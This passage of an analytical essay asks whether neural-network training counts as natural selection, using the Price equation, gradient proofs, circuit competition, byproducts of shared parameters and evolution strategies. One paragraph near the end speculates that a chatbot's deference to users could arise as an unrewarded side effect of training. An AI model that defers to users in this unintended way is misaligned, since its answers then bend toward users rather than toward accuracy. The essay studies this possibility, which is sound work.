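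Gardner replies that the footballer's answer is useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game, and he values the equation in the same way, as a definition of selection rather than a prediction. His definition is broad enough to cover differences across space, so it would presumably include the two towns. But he reserves *natural* selection for cases where the members are organisms, the trait is the heritable part of their phenotype, and *w* is their Darwinian fitness. So even on his account, fitting the equation does not put gradient descent in the same class as the evolution of bacteria.

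The equation can still distinguish between processes that produce similar trends. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs and on average copied them faithfully. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but simplified them so much that songs still became simpler over time. Complexity declined almost identically in all three, but the selection term showed selection for simplicity in the first, near-zero selection in the second and selection for complexity in the third.

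Nettle explains that biologists seldom worry about this because DNA copying is faithful and mutation is random with respect to function. The transmission term is therefore usually close to zero, and steady improvement points to selection. In a network, steady improvement during training is weak evidence of selection, because each gradient update changes the parameters in a direction already calculated to help.

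A nonzero selection term also doesn't show that the trait caused the success. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, note that trait and fitness may both be effects of something else. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* a trait only if the trait causes success, but there is selection *of* every trait correlated with success. The covariance can be the same whether or not the trait causes success. It can also be zero when a trait does help, if selection on another trait cancels the benefit.

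The selection and transmission terms do not always measure separate contributions. Suppose that, of the three parents, only the third has offspring that fall short of it, each by 0.6. The selection term is 0.33, the transmission term is −0.3, and the average rises by 0.03. If the parents had equal numbers of offspring, the average would fall by 0.2. Selection therefore made a difference of 0.23, less than the 0.33 in its term, because it also increased the share of offspring that fell short. Okasha and Otsuka argue that dividing the change between causes is more like asking where the money in a purse came from than like sorting it into coins and notes. It requires a causal model from outside the equation. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, rejects their counterfactual method and prefers to take partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side.

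Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes a similar complaint about Frank's law, which he calls "taxonomic rather than generative". The law lets us sort an optimiser's parts into force, metric, bias and noise, but it doesn't show what fitness landscape or mode of reproduction could produce the optimiser, or whether the optimiser faithfully simulates an evolving population. Grimmer argues that Adam does so only with an altered momentum term, yet it fits the law without that change. He also objects that Frank adds the noise without deriving it from genetic drift, and he offers a construction that does derive it.

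I think Grimmer's complaint is decisive against using the law to classify a process as selection.

 It does not touch the law's other use, which is to carry results from one field to another.

### Results that carry over

One such result is the expected gain from a step, which in both evolution and gradient descent equals the force times the distance moved. For the three parents, that is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17, so if fitness keeps the same relation to the trait, the offspring will be 17% fitter on average than their parents. For the parameter *a*, it is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, but the error falls by only 0.36 because the slope flattens along the way. The geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem has the same limitation, since it gives the gain from changes in gene frequencies while each gene's average effect stays fixed. Frank notes in the later paper that gradient descent likewise relies on partial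 derivatives, which measure the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed.

A result about efficiency also carries over, though not to plain gradient descent. The squared Fisher–Rao length measures how far a set of shares has moved. It is the sum, over all the shares, of the squared change in each share divided by its original value. For the three parents this is 1/6, or about 0.17, the same as the expected gain. Frank shows that no other reweighting of the same length would have raised performance more. Natural gradient descent has the matching property because its metric comes from the same measure of distance. But the measure needs a set of weighted alternatives, and a single network has none, so an engineer must first invent a distribution over parameter values. The result holds exactly for Bayesian updating, which needs no invented distribution.

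Other results carry over only under certain conditions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation for a model in which AI systems design their successors. It also derives a version of Fisher's theorem for the case without mutation, but average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

Forecasting also takes more than the equation, because we can't tell from the three parents' numbers how many offspring the next generation will leave. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains what else is needed. If a population contains only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so a biologist can repeat the calculation each generation. For a trait that varies continuously, one simple way to do this is to assume that its values follow a bell curve.

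## Proofs that evolving populations follow gradients

If the values of a trait follow a bell curve, the Price equation becomes a rule for climbing a slope. The geneticist Russell Lande derived this rule in the 1970s, and Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, analyses it as a form of gradient ascent. For a single trait that offspring fully inherit, it reads

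Δ*z̄* = *V* × slope of ln *W̄*

Here *V* is the variance of the trait, *W̄* is the population's mean fitness, and the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of *W̄* rises as the average trait value increases.

To compare this with gradient descent, suppose that the members of a population differ in *a*, the parameter from the first worked example, and that their fitness is proportional to e^(−(*a* − 1)²), so that fitness is highest where the error is lowest. If the average of *a* is 0 and its variance is 0.01, the next generation's average is 0.0196. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would move a single value of *a* from 0 to 0.02. The population's average moves slightly less because the variation among its members flattens the slope that the average climbs.

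Lande's rule takes the spread of values as given. Several newer proofs begin with single mutations and derive a gradient from them.

### One parent and one mutant

A very small population is enough. Suppose a single-celled organism with *a* = 0 divides into an exact clone and a mutant, whose *a* is 0.1 higher or lower with equal probability. One of the two cells dies and the other becomes the next parent. Let the mutant's chance of survival be 1/(1 + e^*D*), where *D* is its error minus the clone's. If the errors are equal, the chance is one half.

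A mutant at 0.1 has an error of 0.81 against the clone's 1, so it survives with a probability of 0.547. A mutant at −0.1 has an error of 1.21 and survives with a probability of 0.448. If the clone survives, nothing changes. The expected step is therefore

½ × 0.1 × 0.547 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.448 ≈ 0.005

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0025 would take the same step. For small mutations, the difference in survival is proportional to the slope, although nothing in the process calculates the slope.

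With several parameters, the proof relies on symmetry. It assumes that mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction. Each mutation that points to one side of the steepest uphill direction then has an equally likely counterpart that points just as far to the other side and helps just as much. Their sideways parts cancel on average, so the expected step points along the gradient. Whether its length is proportional to the slope depends on the rule for survival.

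The argument extends to a population of any size if each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. The mutant's chance of taking over the population then replaces its chance of survival in the argument. If several mutations spread at once in an asexual population, they compete and the argument fails. It can still hold if recombination mixes genes thoroughly, because each mutation can then spread or vanish independently, and the sum of those that spread points along the gradient on average. This requires that fitness not depend on who else is in the population and that the mutations be too small to change one another's effects.

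### Mutation with probabilistic acceptance

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, used only one network. At each step they added a random amount to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². They accepted the change if the error fell, and accepted it with probability e^(−β*D*) if the error rose by *D*, where a larger β makes the rule stricter. They proved that when σ is small, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with a variance of σ² per step.

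With σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the learning rate is 0.005. The expected step from *a* = 0 is about 0.01, a tenth of the typical size of a mutation. A single run looks much like a random walk, and the gradient shows only in the average of many runs.

The strictest rule accepts a change only if the error does not rise. The expected step still points along the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness, because the rule accepts small and large improvements alike. This corresponds to clipped gradient descent, which engineers use to limit the size of steps.

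Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging independent runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The match broke down when they made the mutations much larger. A process with such large mutations may still learn, but in general it no longer follows the gradient.

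They also point out that the result does not require a population. Their network tries changes and keeps some of them, but it does not reproduce or compete with other networks.

### A limit of a population-genetic model

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, stay closer to biology. They start from a model by the geneticists John Gillespie and Allen Orr, in which a population adapts through a series of beneficial mutations, and make three assumptions:

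- Organisms are haploid, meaning that they carry one copy of each gene.
- Selection is strong enough to outweigh chance. In symbols, *Ns* is much greater than 1, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the typical advantage of a mutation.
- Mutations are rare. *N* times the mutation rate per site is less than 1, so each new mutation has time to spread on its own merits.

They turn this model into a class of algorithms that change the parameters at random, measure each altered version separately and keep the best. They prove that the chosen step converges on average to the step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data. The proof requires the number of altered versions to grow without limit, the step size to shrink towards zero, and the landscape to be smooth and have a slope. The result holds because the landscape very close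 to the current parameters is almost a tilted plane, so the best reachable point lies straight uphill, and enough random tries will land close to it.

The theorem does not apply directly to the biological model, because *N* is the number of organisms in the assumptions but the number of mutants the algorithm tests at each step in the theorem. Few organisms carry a new mutation at any one time, so the theorem's limit is closer to an exhaustive search of the neighbourhood than to a population in which mutations are rare.

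Exhaustive search is also hopeless in a large network. In two dimensions, a random direction has a one-in-six chance of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient. In 100 dimensions, the formula from Kucharavy and colleagues puts the chance below one in 10^30. They reply that SGD doesn't follow the exact gradient either. In their network of about 10,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, updates from different batches of four images typically pointed about 80 degrees apart. A mutation therefore only has to resemble one of many acceptable updates.

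With 20 random tries per step, the same network reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. That is far better than guessing among ten digits, but well below what gradient descent usually achieves on this easy task. Kucharavy and colleagues found that the mutations that reduced the error were mostly at right angles to each other, and a statistical test could not distinguish their angles from those between random directions. This suggests that, with so few tries, each successful step had only a slight component along the gradient, so the algorithm improved the network without taking the steps that gradient descent would take.

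### Grimmer's noise relation

Grimmer derives a family of optimisers from asexual evolution. He starts with a population so large that chance has no effect on it. Each genotype multiplies according to its fitness, and mutation then adds a random amount with variance μ² to each parameter of the offspring. He also assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on its competitors. We can then divide the population into groups however we like, follow each group separately and combine them again, weighted by how much each has grown. The result is exactly what the undivided population would have produced.

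If the values of *a* in a small group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.01, and the fitness function is the same as before, the average moves by about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in one generation. The group's variance therefore acts as its learning rate. But mutation adds to the variance in every generation. If μ² is 0.001, the variance rises to about 0.011 after one generation, and before long the group would be too spread out for a single slope to describe how fitness changes across it.

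Grimmer solves this by following a narrower group within the first one, chosen at random. The narrower groups have different averages, so picking one of them shifts the average by a random amount, and this shift is the lineage's genetic drift. For bell curves, the variance that the group loses by narrowing equals the variance of the shift. This gives the noise relation, which in one dimension is

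*w*² = μ² − (*V*(next) − *V*)

where *w*² is the variance of the random shift and *V* is the variance of the group. With many parameters, matrices replace the numbers. This version ignores the small effect of selection on the group's variance, which Grimmer's full version includes.

Under this relation, lowering the learning rate increases the noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, the lineage's noise has a variance of 0.001, so a typical random shift is about 0.03, larger than the step of 0.02 that selection causes. Lowering the rate to 0.008 raises the variance to 0.003. Raising the rate to 0.011 removes the noise, and the rate can't go any higher because a variance cannot be negative.

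An optimiser that satisfies this relation simulates one lineage of the imagined population. Grimmer shows that SGD can do this once an engineer adds the right noise, and so can many approximations of two more advanced methods, Newton's method and natural gradient descent. The logarithm of fitness must also be close to a quadratic curve across the group, and the engineer must set the group's variance without using the slope at its new position. Some optimisers that adjust their learning rates to recent gradients therefore have to leave out the latest gradient.

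Adam needs a larger change, because its momentum keeps the parameters moving even where the current gradient is zero. A population has no such momentum, because without fitness differences a lineage can move only by drift. Grimmer therefore uses the past gradients to increase the group's variance in their direction. The momentum keeps its full strength when the current gradient points the same way as the past ones, and disappears when the current gradient is at right angles to them (after Adam's rescaling of the parameters). The altered version still solved a standard test in which the optimiser must follow a narrow, curving ridge.

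The freedom to choose groups also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose we follow one individual, then one of its offspring, and so on. This group has only one member at a time, so its variance is always zero, the slope has no effect, and the lineage wanders at random. Selection appears only when we recombine the lineages and give more weight to those that wandered uphill. The population is the same as before, but no lineage in it follows a gradient.

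### Genetic drift and the noise of gradient descent

These processes and SGD are all random, but in different ways. Under genetic drift, if half of 100 haploid organisms carry a variant that has no effect on fitness, its share in the next generation will typically differ from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 organisms, the difference is about half a percentage point. The size of the typical change depends only on the population size and the variant's current share, and drift stops once every member has the same variant, unless a new mutation arises.

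The noise of SGD comes from the data. It depends on how the algorithm draws its batches and on how much the gradients of individual examples differ, as *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. Suppose two training examples have errors *a*² and (*a* − 2)². Their average is (*a* − 1)² + 1, which is lowest at *a* = 1. The slopes of the two examples at that point are 2 and −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, *a* moves to 0.8 or 1.2. If both examples had the error (*a* − 1)², both slopes would be zero at *a* = 1 and the noise would vanish.

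The noise therefore changes as the parameters change, as *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) also notes. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) concludes that batch noise has only a weak effect once the error is close to zero. Drift has no such limit, and Grimmer describes a lineage that eventually drifts out of a maze with flat corridors, where every genotype has the same fitness. A network in a corridor where no example's error changed with the parameters would have no gradient and no batch noise, so it would stay where it was.

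SGD's random steps also differ from symmetric mutations in direction. Suppose each example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, and the average push is zero. SGD will then move the parameters up and down together, whereas symmetric mutations would move them independently. A model with the correct average step can therefore still misrepresent which changes occur together.

A closer biological match to batch noise is an environment that varies. In Grimmer's construction, a new batch corresponds to a generation that faces new conditions, and drift is a separate source of noise. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, consider a population whose members face different conditions within the same generation. They found that this adds a form of noise similar to that of batches. In a simplified version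 of their model, a population of *N* organisms behaves like one of size

*N* / (1 + *v*/*f*²)

where *f* is the average fitness and *v* is the variance of fitness across conditions. If *v* equals *f*², the population behaves as if it were half its size. In simulations with 128 organisms, the extra noise favoured genotypes that did reasonably well everywhere over those with a higher average but less reliable results. But this effect needs many organisms meeting different conditions side by side, whereas SGD usually applies one batch to one network.

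### Where the match breaks down

Each proof leaves out features of real evolution, real training or both.

| Feature | Why it breaks the match | Does ordinary training have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Offspring can combine changes from two parents, so they need not be a small step from either | No, if there is only one network |
| Several mutants at once | In an asexual population, a helpful mutation can lose to a better one | No, because each update produces one new set of parameters |
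| Large mutations | The slope at the starting point no longer predicts the change in fitness | Often, as large learning rates |
| Fitness that depends on competitors | The landscape changes as the population does | Not in pretraining, but a model that trains against copies of itself has it |
| Momentum | The parameters keep moving where the slope is zero | Usually, for example with Adam |
| Noise from data sampling | Its size and direction depend on the examples, not on population size or mutation | Nearly always |

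GRPO also scores each answer relative to the others in its group, but those are competing outputs of one network, not competing networks.

The effect of large steps can be worked out exactly in one dimension. Ridenhour gives a computer-checked proof that the average settles at a peak if the variance, or the learning rate, times the curvature of the landscape stays safely below 2. The error (*a* − 1)² has a curvature of 2, so gradient descent fails with any learning rate above 1. At 1.1 it moves from 0 to 2.2, then to −0.44, and each step lands further from the target than the last. The population in the first example can never overshoot like this, because a larger variance would speed it up but also flatten the slope. Ridenhour shows that its average always stops short of the peak. Lande's rule and gradient descent therefore agree only for small steps.

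Recombination and competition among mutants are common in nature but absent from the training of a single network. Large steps, momentum and batch noise are common in training. The proofs describe a simplified process between natural evolution and network training, so their results need checking before anyone applies them to either.

### From a shared path to a shared process

Where their assumptions hold, the proofs show that a population's average, or the average over many lineages, can move as gradient descent does. Some predictions therefore carry over between the two, such as which way a small step will go and when a large one will overshoot. But a process can move this way without containing a population. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from work in the 1990s on particles in a force field. A particle that drifts through a thick liquid while heat jostles it obeys the same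 equation as their network, but it does not evolve by natural selection.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless classes SGD as cumulative selection on the parameters. It considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, whereas mutation is random. On Godfrey-Smith's view, bias alone does not rule out selection. The greater difficulty is that plain gradient descent has no alternatives to select from. By contrast, the dividing cell produces a mutant that may die, and Whitelam and colleagues' network undergoes trial changes that may be rejected.

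The Price equation puts the two changes in different terms. In the example of the dividing cell, mutations average out to zero, so the expected change of 0.005 comes entirely from the selection term. When a single network makes the same move by gradient descent, the change comes entirely from the transmission term. We could not tell which had happened if we knew only that *a* moved by 0.005.

Biologists' criteria for adaptation depend on that difference, because they require variants that succeed or fail according to their effects. Grimmer's construction includes such variants, but they belong to an imagined population around the network, and the optimiser never tests them. To apply the criteria to an actual training run, we would have to find variants within it.

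## What varies and what is inherited in one training run

A network in training has only one set of weights, which make up most of its parameters, at any time. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so inheritance from one step to the next is almost perfect. But no other sets compete with it, and the change is transformational in Levins and Lewontin's sense. Anyone who wants to call gradient descent selection has to find variants elsewhere, such as among settings close to the current one, copies saved earlier in the run, or parts inside the network.

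### The settings that the gradient compares

A slope can be read as a comparison between two nearby points. Take the error (*a* − 1)² near *a* = 0. It is 0.998001 at *a* = 0.001 and 1.002001 at *a* = −0.001. Dividing the difference by the distance between the two points gives the slope at 0, which is −2. Gradient descent can therefore be described as if it tested the two neighbours and moved towards the better one. In a large network, the neighbours would be every setting a short distance away.

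No network with those settings ever exists, however, so none can pass anything on. Engineers calculate the slopes by backpropagation, which means running the network on some data, measuring the error, and then working backwards with the chain rule of calculus to find how the error depends on each parameter. One backward pass gives every slope without trying out any neighbours. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a similar contrast between gradient descent, which estimates a slope, and natural selection, which involves no estimate and simply results from genotypes reproducing at different rates.

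### Whether possible competitors are enough

One could argue that an explanation by selection doesn't require rival variants to exist. Selection explains why one variant is there instead of another, and the slope of the error seems to explain a parameter's value in the same way. The parameter moved to 0.2 and not to −0.2 because a higher *a* reduces the error. If the error had been (*a* + 1)², it would have moved to −0.2. The outcome depends on how the parameter affects the error, much as Sober's definition of an adaptation requires. If someone had built a second network at −0.2, watched it do worse and deleted it, we would still give the same reason for the 0.2.

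*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* defends a related view, that selection needs options but not a population. A diner can select a dish from a single copy of the menu. The paper's main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10^25 years to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once it appears, about ten minutes is enough. There is only one lock, and it doesn't reproduce. The paper argues that there is no need to treat the possible letters as an "abstract population", since the changes to the lock already explain the result.

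The lock shows that improvements can accumulate without a population, but not that they can accumulate without actual variants. Every wrong letter appears on a wheel before another replaces it, so the variants exist one after another, like the trial changes in Whitelam and colleagues' network. In gradient descent, by contrast, −0.2 never appears.

For gradient descent, the paper relies on persistence instead. Settings with a large error change quickly because the slope there is steep, while those close to the best setting last longer because the slope flattens. This is true of (*a* − 1)², but other error functions can have shallow slopes where the error is high. A network on such a plateau may keep nearly the same weights for a long time without performing well.

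There are two stronger reasons to insist on actual competitors. First, if merely possible competitors were enough, too many processes would count as selection. An engineer who designs a bridge on paper also compares possible designs and chooses the one with the best calculated result, but nobody would say that the bridge evolved by natural selection. Second, whoever describes the process can choose the possible competitors, and so can say that 0.2 beat −0.2, that it beat 0.1, or that it lost to 1. When a bird picks a white moth off a dark trunk, however, there is a fact about which other moths were there. Several of the biologists' criteria depend on facts of this kind, such as how much fitness varied and which traits occurred together.

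Variants that could have existed but never did can help explain why a parameter moved one way and not the other, and this may be enough to say that training favoured an effect. But because these variants never existed, they have no survival rate to measure.

### Checkpoints

Engineers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and each one closely resembles the one before. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) describes deep learning as two nested evolutionary algorithms. In the inner loop, the algorithm measures the error and uses the slope of the error to move to a better set of weights. In the outer loop, engineers try different settings for training.

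The outer loop can involve real competition, since an engineer may train ten networks and keep only the best. The inner loop, which is gradient descent within one run, discards nothing. If the learning rate is too large, a step can overshoot and raise the error, and plain gradient descent continues from the worse network. Each checkpoint has exactly one successor, whether it is good or bad, so checkpoints don't differ in fitness. An engineer can later select the best checkpoint for release, which is selection among actual variants, but this happens after gradient descent has produced them.

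### Circuits inside the network

The parts of a network are better candidates for selection, because many of them exist at the same time. A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Researchers say that circuits compete when the growth of one slows or reverses the growth of another.

The idea that training selects among existing parts owes much to a 2019 paper by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their random starting values and trained again. The thinned networks often did about as well as the full ones. According to their lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains such a subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", from the start. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* takes this to suggest that gradient descent is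 largely a search for the best subnetwork. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis holds broadly, but that winning tickets are still very hard to identify before training.

However, the 2019 result doesn't show that tickets compete. Gradient descent adjusted the whole network, and a researcher then picked out the subnetwork and deleted the rest. To see whether the parts compete, we have to follow them during training.

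Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied which representations survive training in networks that learn to add as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. These networks represent numbers as points around circles. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, all faintly present in the random starting values. Typically only three to five survived. The stronger a circle was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the rest, it survived nearly every time. No circle could solve the task alone, and the network needed three to bring the error close to zero.

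A small example shows why a head start matters. Let two circuits contribute to one output, with each contribution the product of two parameters, and let the error be (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ − 1)². The slope for *x*₁ is

2(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ − 1) × *y*₁

Both circuits share the bracket, which is zero once their contributions add up to 1, so neither circuit changes after that. The factor *y*₁ makes a circuit grow in proportion to its own strength, much as a colony of bacteria does. With a small learning rate, if both parameters start at 0.02 in the first circuit and at 0.01 in the second, all four grow by the same percentage at each step, and training ends with contributions of 0.8 and 0.2.

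The first circuit ends up doing most of the work, although the second would have done it equally well. Both grew at the same percentage rate throughout, so they were equally fit. If the first circuit's product had counted double in the output, its rate would have been twice as high, and it would have been fitter. A circuit that ends up doing most of the work is therefore not necessarily better than its rivals. The circles in Ding and colleagues' networks are largely interchangeable, so the survival of a particular one may be closer to what Vrba and Gould call sorting than to selection.

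Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, examined winning tickets in very small networks trained to check whether an input satisfies a logical formula. The task is simple enough that they could see which part of the formula each neuron detects. In one network, they kept the largest quarter of the trained first-layer weights and reset these to their starting values. The reduced network scored 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after, compared with 97.8% for the full network. Some neurons had started close to useful patterns by chance. Training completed some of these patterns and undid others, mostly on neurons that already had many patterns close to completion.

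This suggests competition for space, though the evidence is only a correlation with crowding. The study also raises a problem about inheritance, because when Bebchuk and Shavit retrained the thinned networks, a pattern often appeared on a different neuron. It survived only if we count patterns rather than neurons.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a mathematical proof of competition in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. The task is to complete pairs of words. "Alan" is usually followed by "Turing", but in some documents it is followed by "Baker". A network can memorise the usual partner, or it can look back to see what followed "Alan" earlier in the document. Looking back requires three components to work together and memorising only one, so the network learns to memorise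 first. On every question that memory answers correctly, the error is then almost zero, and the looking-back circuit receives almost no gradient. Its average gradient shrinks to roughly this fraction of what it would otherwise be:

*f* + (1 − *f*)*v*

Here *f* is the share of questions about rare words, which the network can't memorise, and *v* is how often a common word has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19. The looking-back circuit will still form, but later than it would without the memorising circuit.

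In a three-layer network, three different looking-back circuits were possible, and the random starting values decided which one formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong initial component in a competing circuit in layers 2 and 3, apparently because that competitor suppressed a third circuit in layers 1 and 3.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies that competed with and helped each other during training. A two-layer transformer received two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third. Early in training, it mostly found the matching character and copied its label. Later it relied on memorised labels, although the correct label still had to appear in the input. The switch took place in layer 1, where the attention heads changed what they attended to,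 while layer 2 stayed almost unchanged and served both strategies. A new network plateaued when trained on data that only the copying strategy could solve, but it soon learned to copy when the researchers gave it the finished network's second layer. The copying strategy therefore emerged partly because of a component that the later strategy also used.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) places the competition one step earlier, among the training examples. Some examples push the network towards the feature it should learn and others towards a shortcut, and each example's payoff is how much the network's error on it falls. But the examples do not reproduce, and they affect what the network learns only through the subnetworks.

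Circuits are actual variants that exist side by side. They keep most of their strength from one step to the next, and some grow at the expense of others. They leave no offspring, so they fit Darden and Cain's scheme, in which reproduction is optional, better than they fit Lewontin's conditions. They are also harder to count than moths, because two circuits can share a whole layer.

### Why gradient descent leaves an idle parameter alone

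Whether a process scores whole variants or calculates a slope for each parameter matters a great deal for byproducts. Suppose a network has a second parameter, *b*, which has no effect on the error (*a* − 1)². Both parameters start at 0. The slope is −2 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first update changes (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), and *b* stays at 0 however long training continues.

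Now suppose that two whole variants compete, (0.2, +1) with an error of 0.64 and (−0.2, −1) with an error of 1.44. If copies of the better one replace the other, the population's average moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1), so the useless parameter moves five times as far as the useful one. In the Price equation, the fitnesses are 2 and 0, and the covariance between fitness and *b* is 1, even though the slope of the error against *b* is zero. This is hitchhiking, the spread of a trait through its association with a favoured one.

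This result depends on the association between *a* and *b*. If the population also contained (0.2, −1) and (−0.2, +1), both variants with *a* = 0.2 would survive and *b* would still average zero. Backpropagation gives the same result as this balanced population, without needing a population. But a real population can't contain every combination of values for billions of parameters, so some useless values will always occur with useful ones by chance.

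Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how much this matters in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and, separately, with evolution strategies, which scores randomly altered copies of the model and moves the parameters towards those that did better. The two methods reached similar accuracies, 74.5% and 75.1%, but evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 times as far. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger ratio, about 1,000.

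Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by showing that most directions in the model are like *b*. An idealised gradient method doesn't move in those directions, while evolution strategies wander in them at random. They predict a distance of

√(α²*Td*/*N*)

where α is the step size, *T* the number of steps, *d* the number of parameters and *N* the number of altered copies per step. With their values of 0.00075, 100, 4 billion and 30, this comes to about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. GRPO moved the parameters by 1.00 on the same scale.

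Under plain gradient descent, an idle parameter such as *b* keeps its random starting value, which makes it noise in Buss and colleagues' terms, not a hitchhiker. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step. In practice, then, *b* may fade towards zero, which isn't hitchhiking either.

### Parameters that serve several behaviours

This protection applies to parameters, but users of a chatbot see behaviours, and one parameter can affect many of them. Suppose the network also has a second output, equal to 3*a* + *b*, which nobody scores. When gradient descent moves *a* from 0 to 0.2 and leaves *b* unchanged, this output rises from 0 to 0.6. It rises only because it depends on *a*, which gradient descent changed to improve the scored output.

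Biologists distinguish pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, from linkage, where separate genes tend to be inherited together because they lie close together on a chromosome. Recombination can eventually separate linked genes, but it can't separate two effects of the same gene. Gradient descent avoids byproducts of chance associations between separate parameters, but not byproducts of pleiotropy.

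Shared parameters are probably common, because sharing can speed up learning. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analysed simplified networks in which different pathways race to reduce the error. A pathway that serves several tasks is updated by all of them, so it learns faster and comes to dominate. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this analysis to networks with ReLUs, standard units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones.

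Hoy and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters almost unchanged, yet training on one task still altered the model's answers on others. Averaged over three runs, the model's answer probabilities shifted 23% as much on the other tasks as on the trained task. With evolution strategies they shifted 53% as much, though both figures varied considerably between runs. Shared parameters may not explain all of GRPO's side effects. GRPO scores whole answers, so unrewarded features can spread along with rewarded ones, as Soubki and colleagues found.

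The chatbot's deference could arise in the same way. If the attention heads that Chen and colleagues identified also carry other information from the prompt, then training that strengthens them for reading comprehension could make the model more deferential, even if no example rewarded deference. Such a side effect need not be permanent. If engineers began to score the example's second output, with a target of zero, *b* would then have a slope, and gradient descent would take it to −3 as *a* settled at 1. This would remove the side effect, but only because the engineers had noticed it and the network had a spare parameter to cancel it.

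## Training with real populations of models

Plain gradient descent adjusts a single network. Other methods create many slightly different networks, score them all and use the scores to determine the next step. Developers also train many models and keep a few. In these cases the competing variants actually exist, and someone can measure how well each one did.

### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies are a family of such methods from the 1970s. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Each round has four steps:

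1. Make 30 variants of the current model by adding random noise from a bell curve to every parameter.
2. Have each variant answer questions, and give it a reward.
3. Convert the rewards to z-scores, calculated in the same way as GRPO's advantages.
4. Multiply each variant's noise by its z-score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the current model.

In symbols, with *N* variants, noise ε, z-scores *Z* and a learning rate α, the update is

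*θ*(new) = *θ* + α × (1/*N*) Σ*Z*ε

In the earlier example, where the error is (*a* − 1)², the model might start with *a* at 0 and have four variants at 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. In units of 0.1, the noise ε is 2, 1, −1 and −2. The variants' errors are 0.64, 0.81, 1.21 and 1.44, which give z-scores of about 1.22, 0.68, −0.58 and −1.31, with lower errors scoring higher. The products of noise and z-score average 1.58, so with α = 0.05, *a* moves to 0.079.

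None of the four variants had that value. The two worst variants also contributed half of the step, because the update moves away from them as well as towards the best. Bacteria that die in a flask don't influence the next generation in this way.

Qiu and colleagues made every variant choose its most probable token each time, so differences in score came only from the variants' parameters. That corresponds to a high value of Godfrey-Smith's S. The variants meet the heredity condition less well, because every variant in the next round comes from the same averaged model and so has no particular parent in the previous round that it resembles more than the others. Evolution strategies therefore fit Darden and Cain's "election" better than they fit Lewontin's conditions.

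### Averaging the variants or copying the winner

An engineer could instead copy the best variant to make the next model. That would be reproduction, and it would carry along more byproducts. Suppose the reward rises steadily in one direction of parameter space and does not change in any other. On average, the best of 30 variants will have moved about 2 standard deviations of the noise in the useful direction. It will also typically have moved 1 standard deviation in any other direction, and the next model will inherit that movement too.

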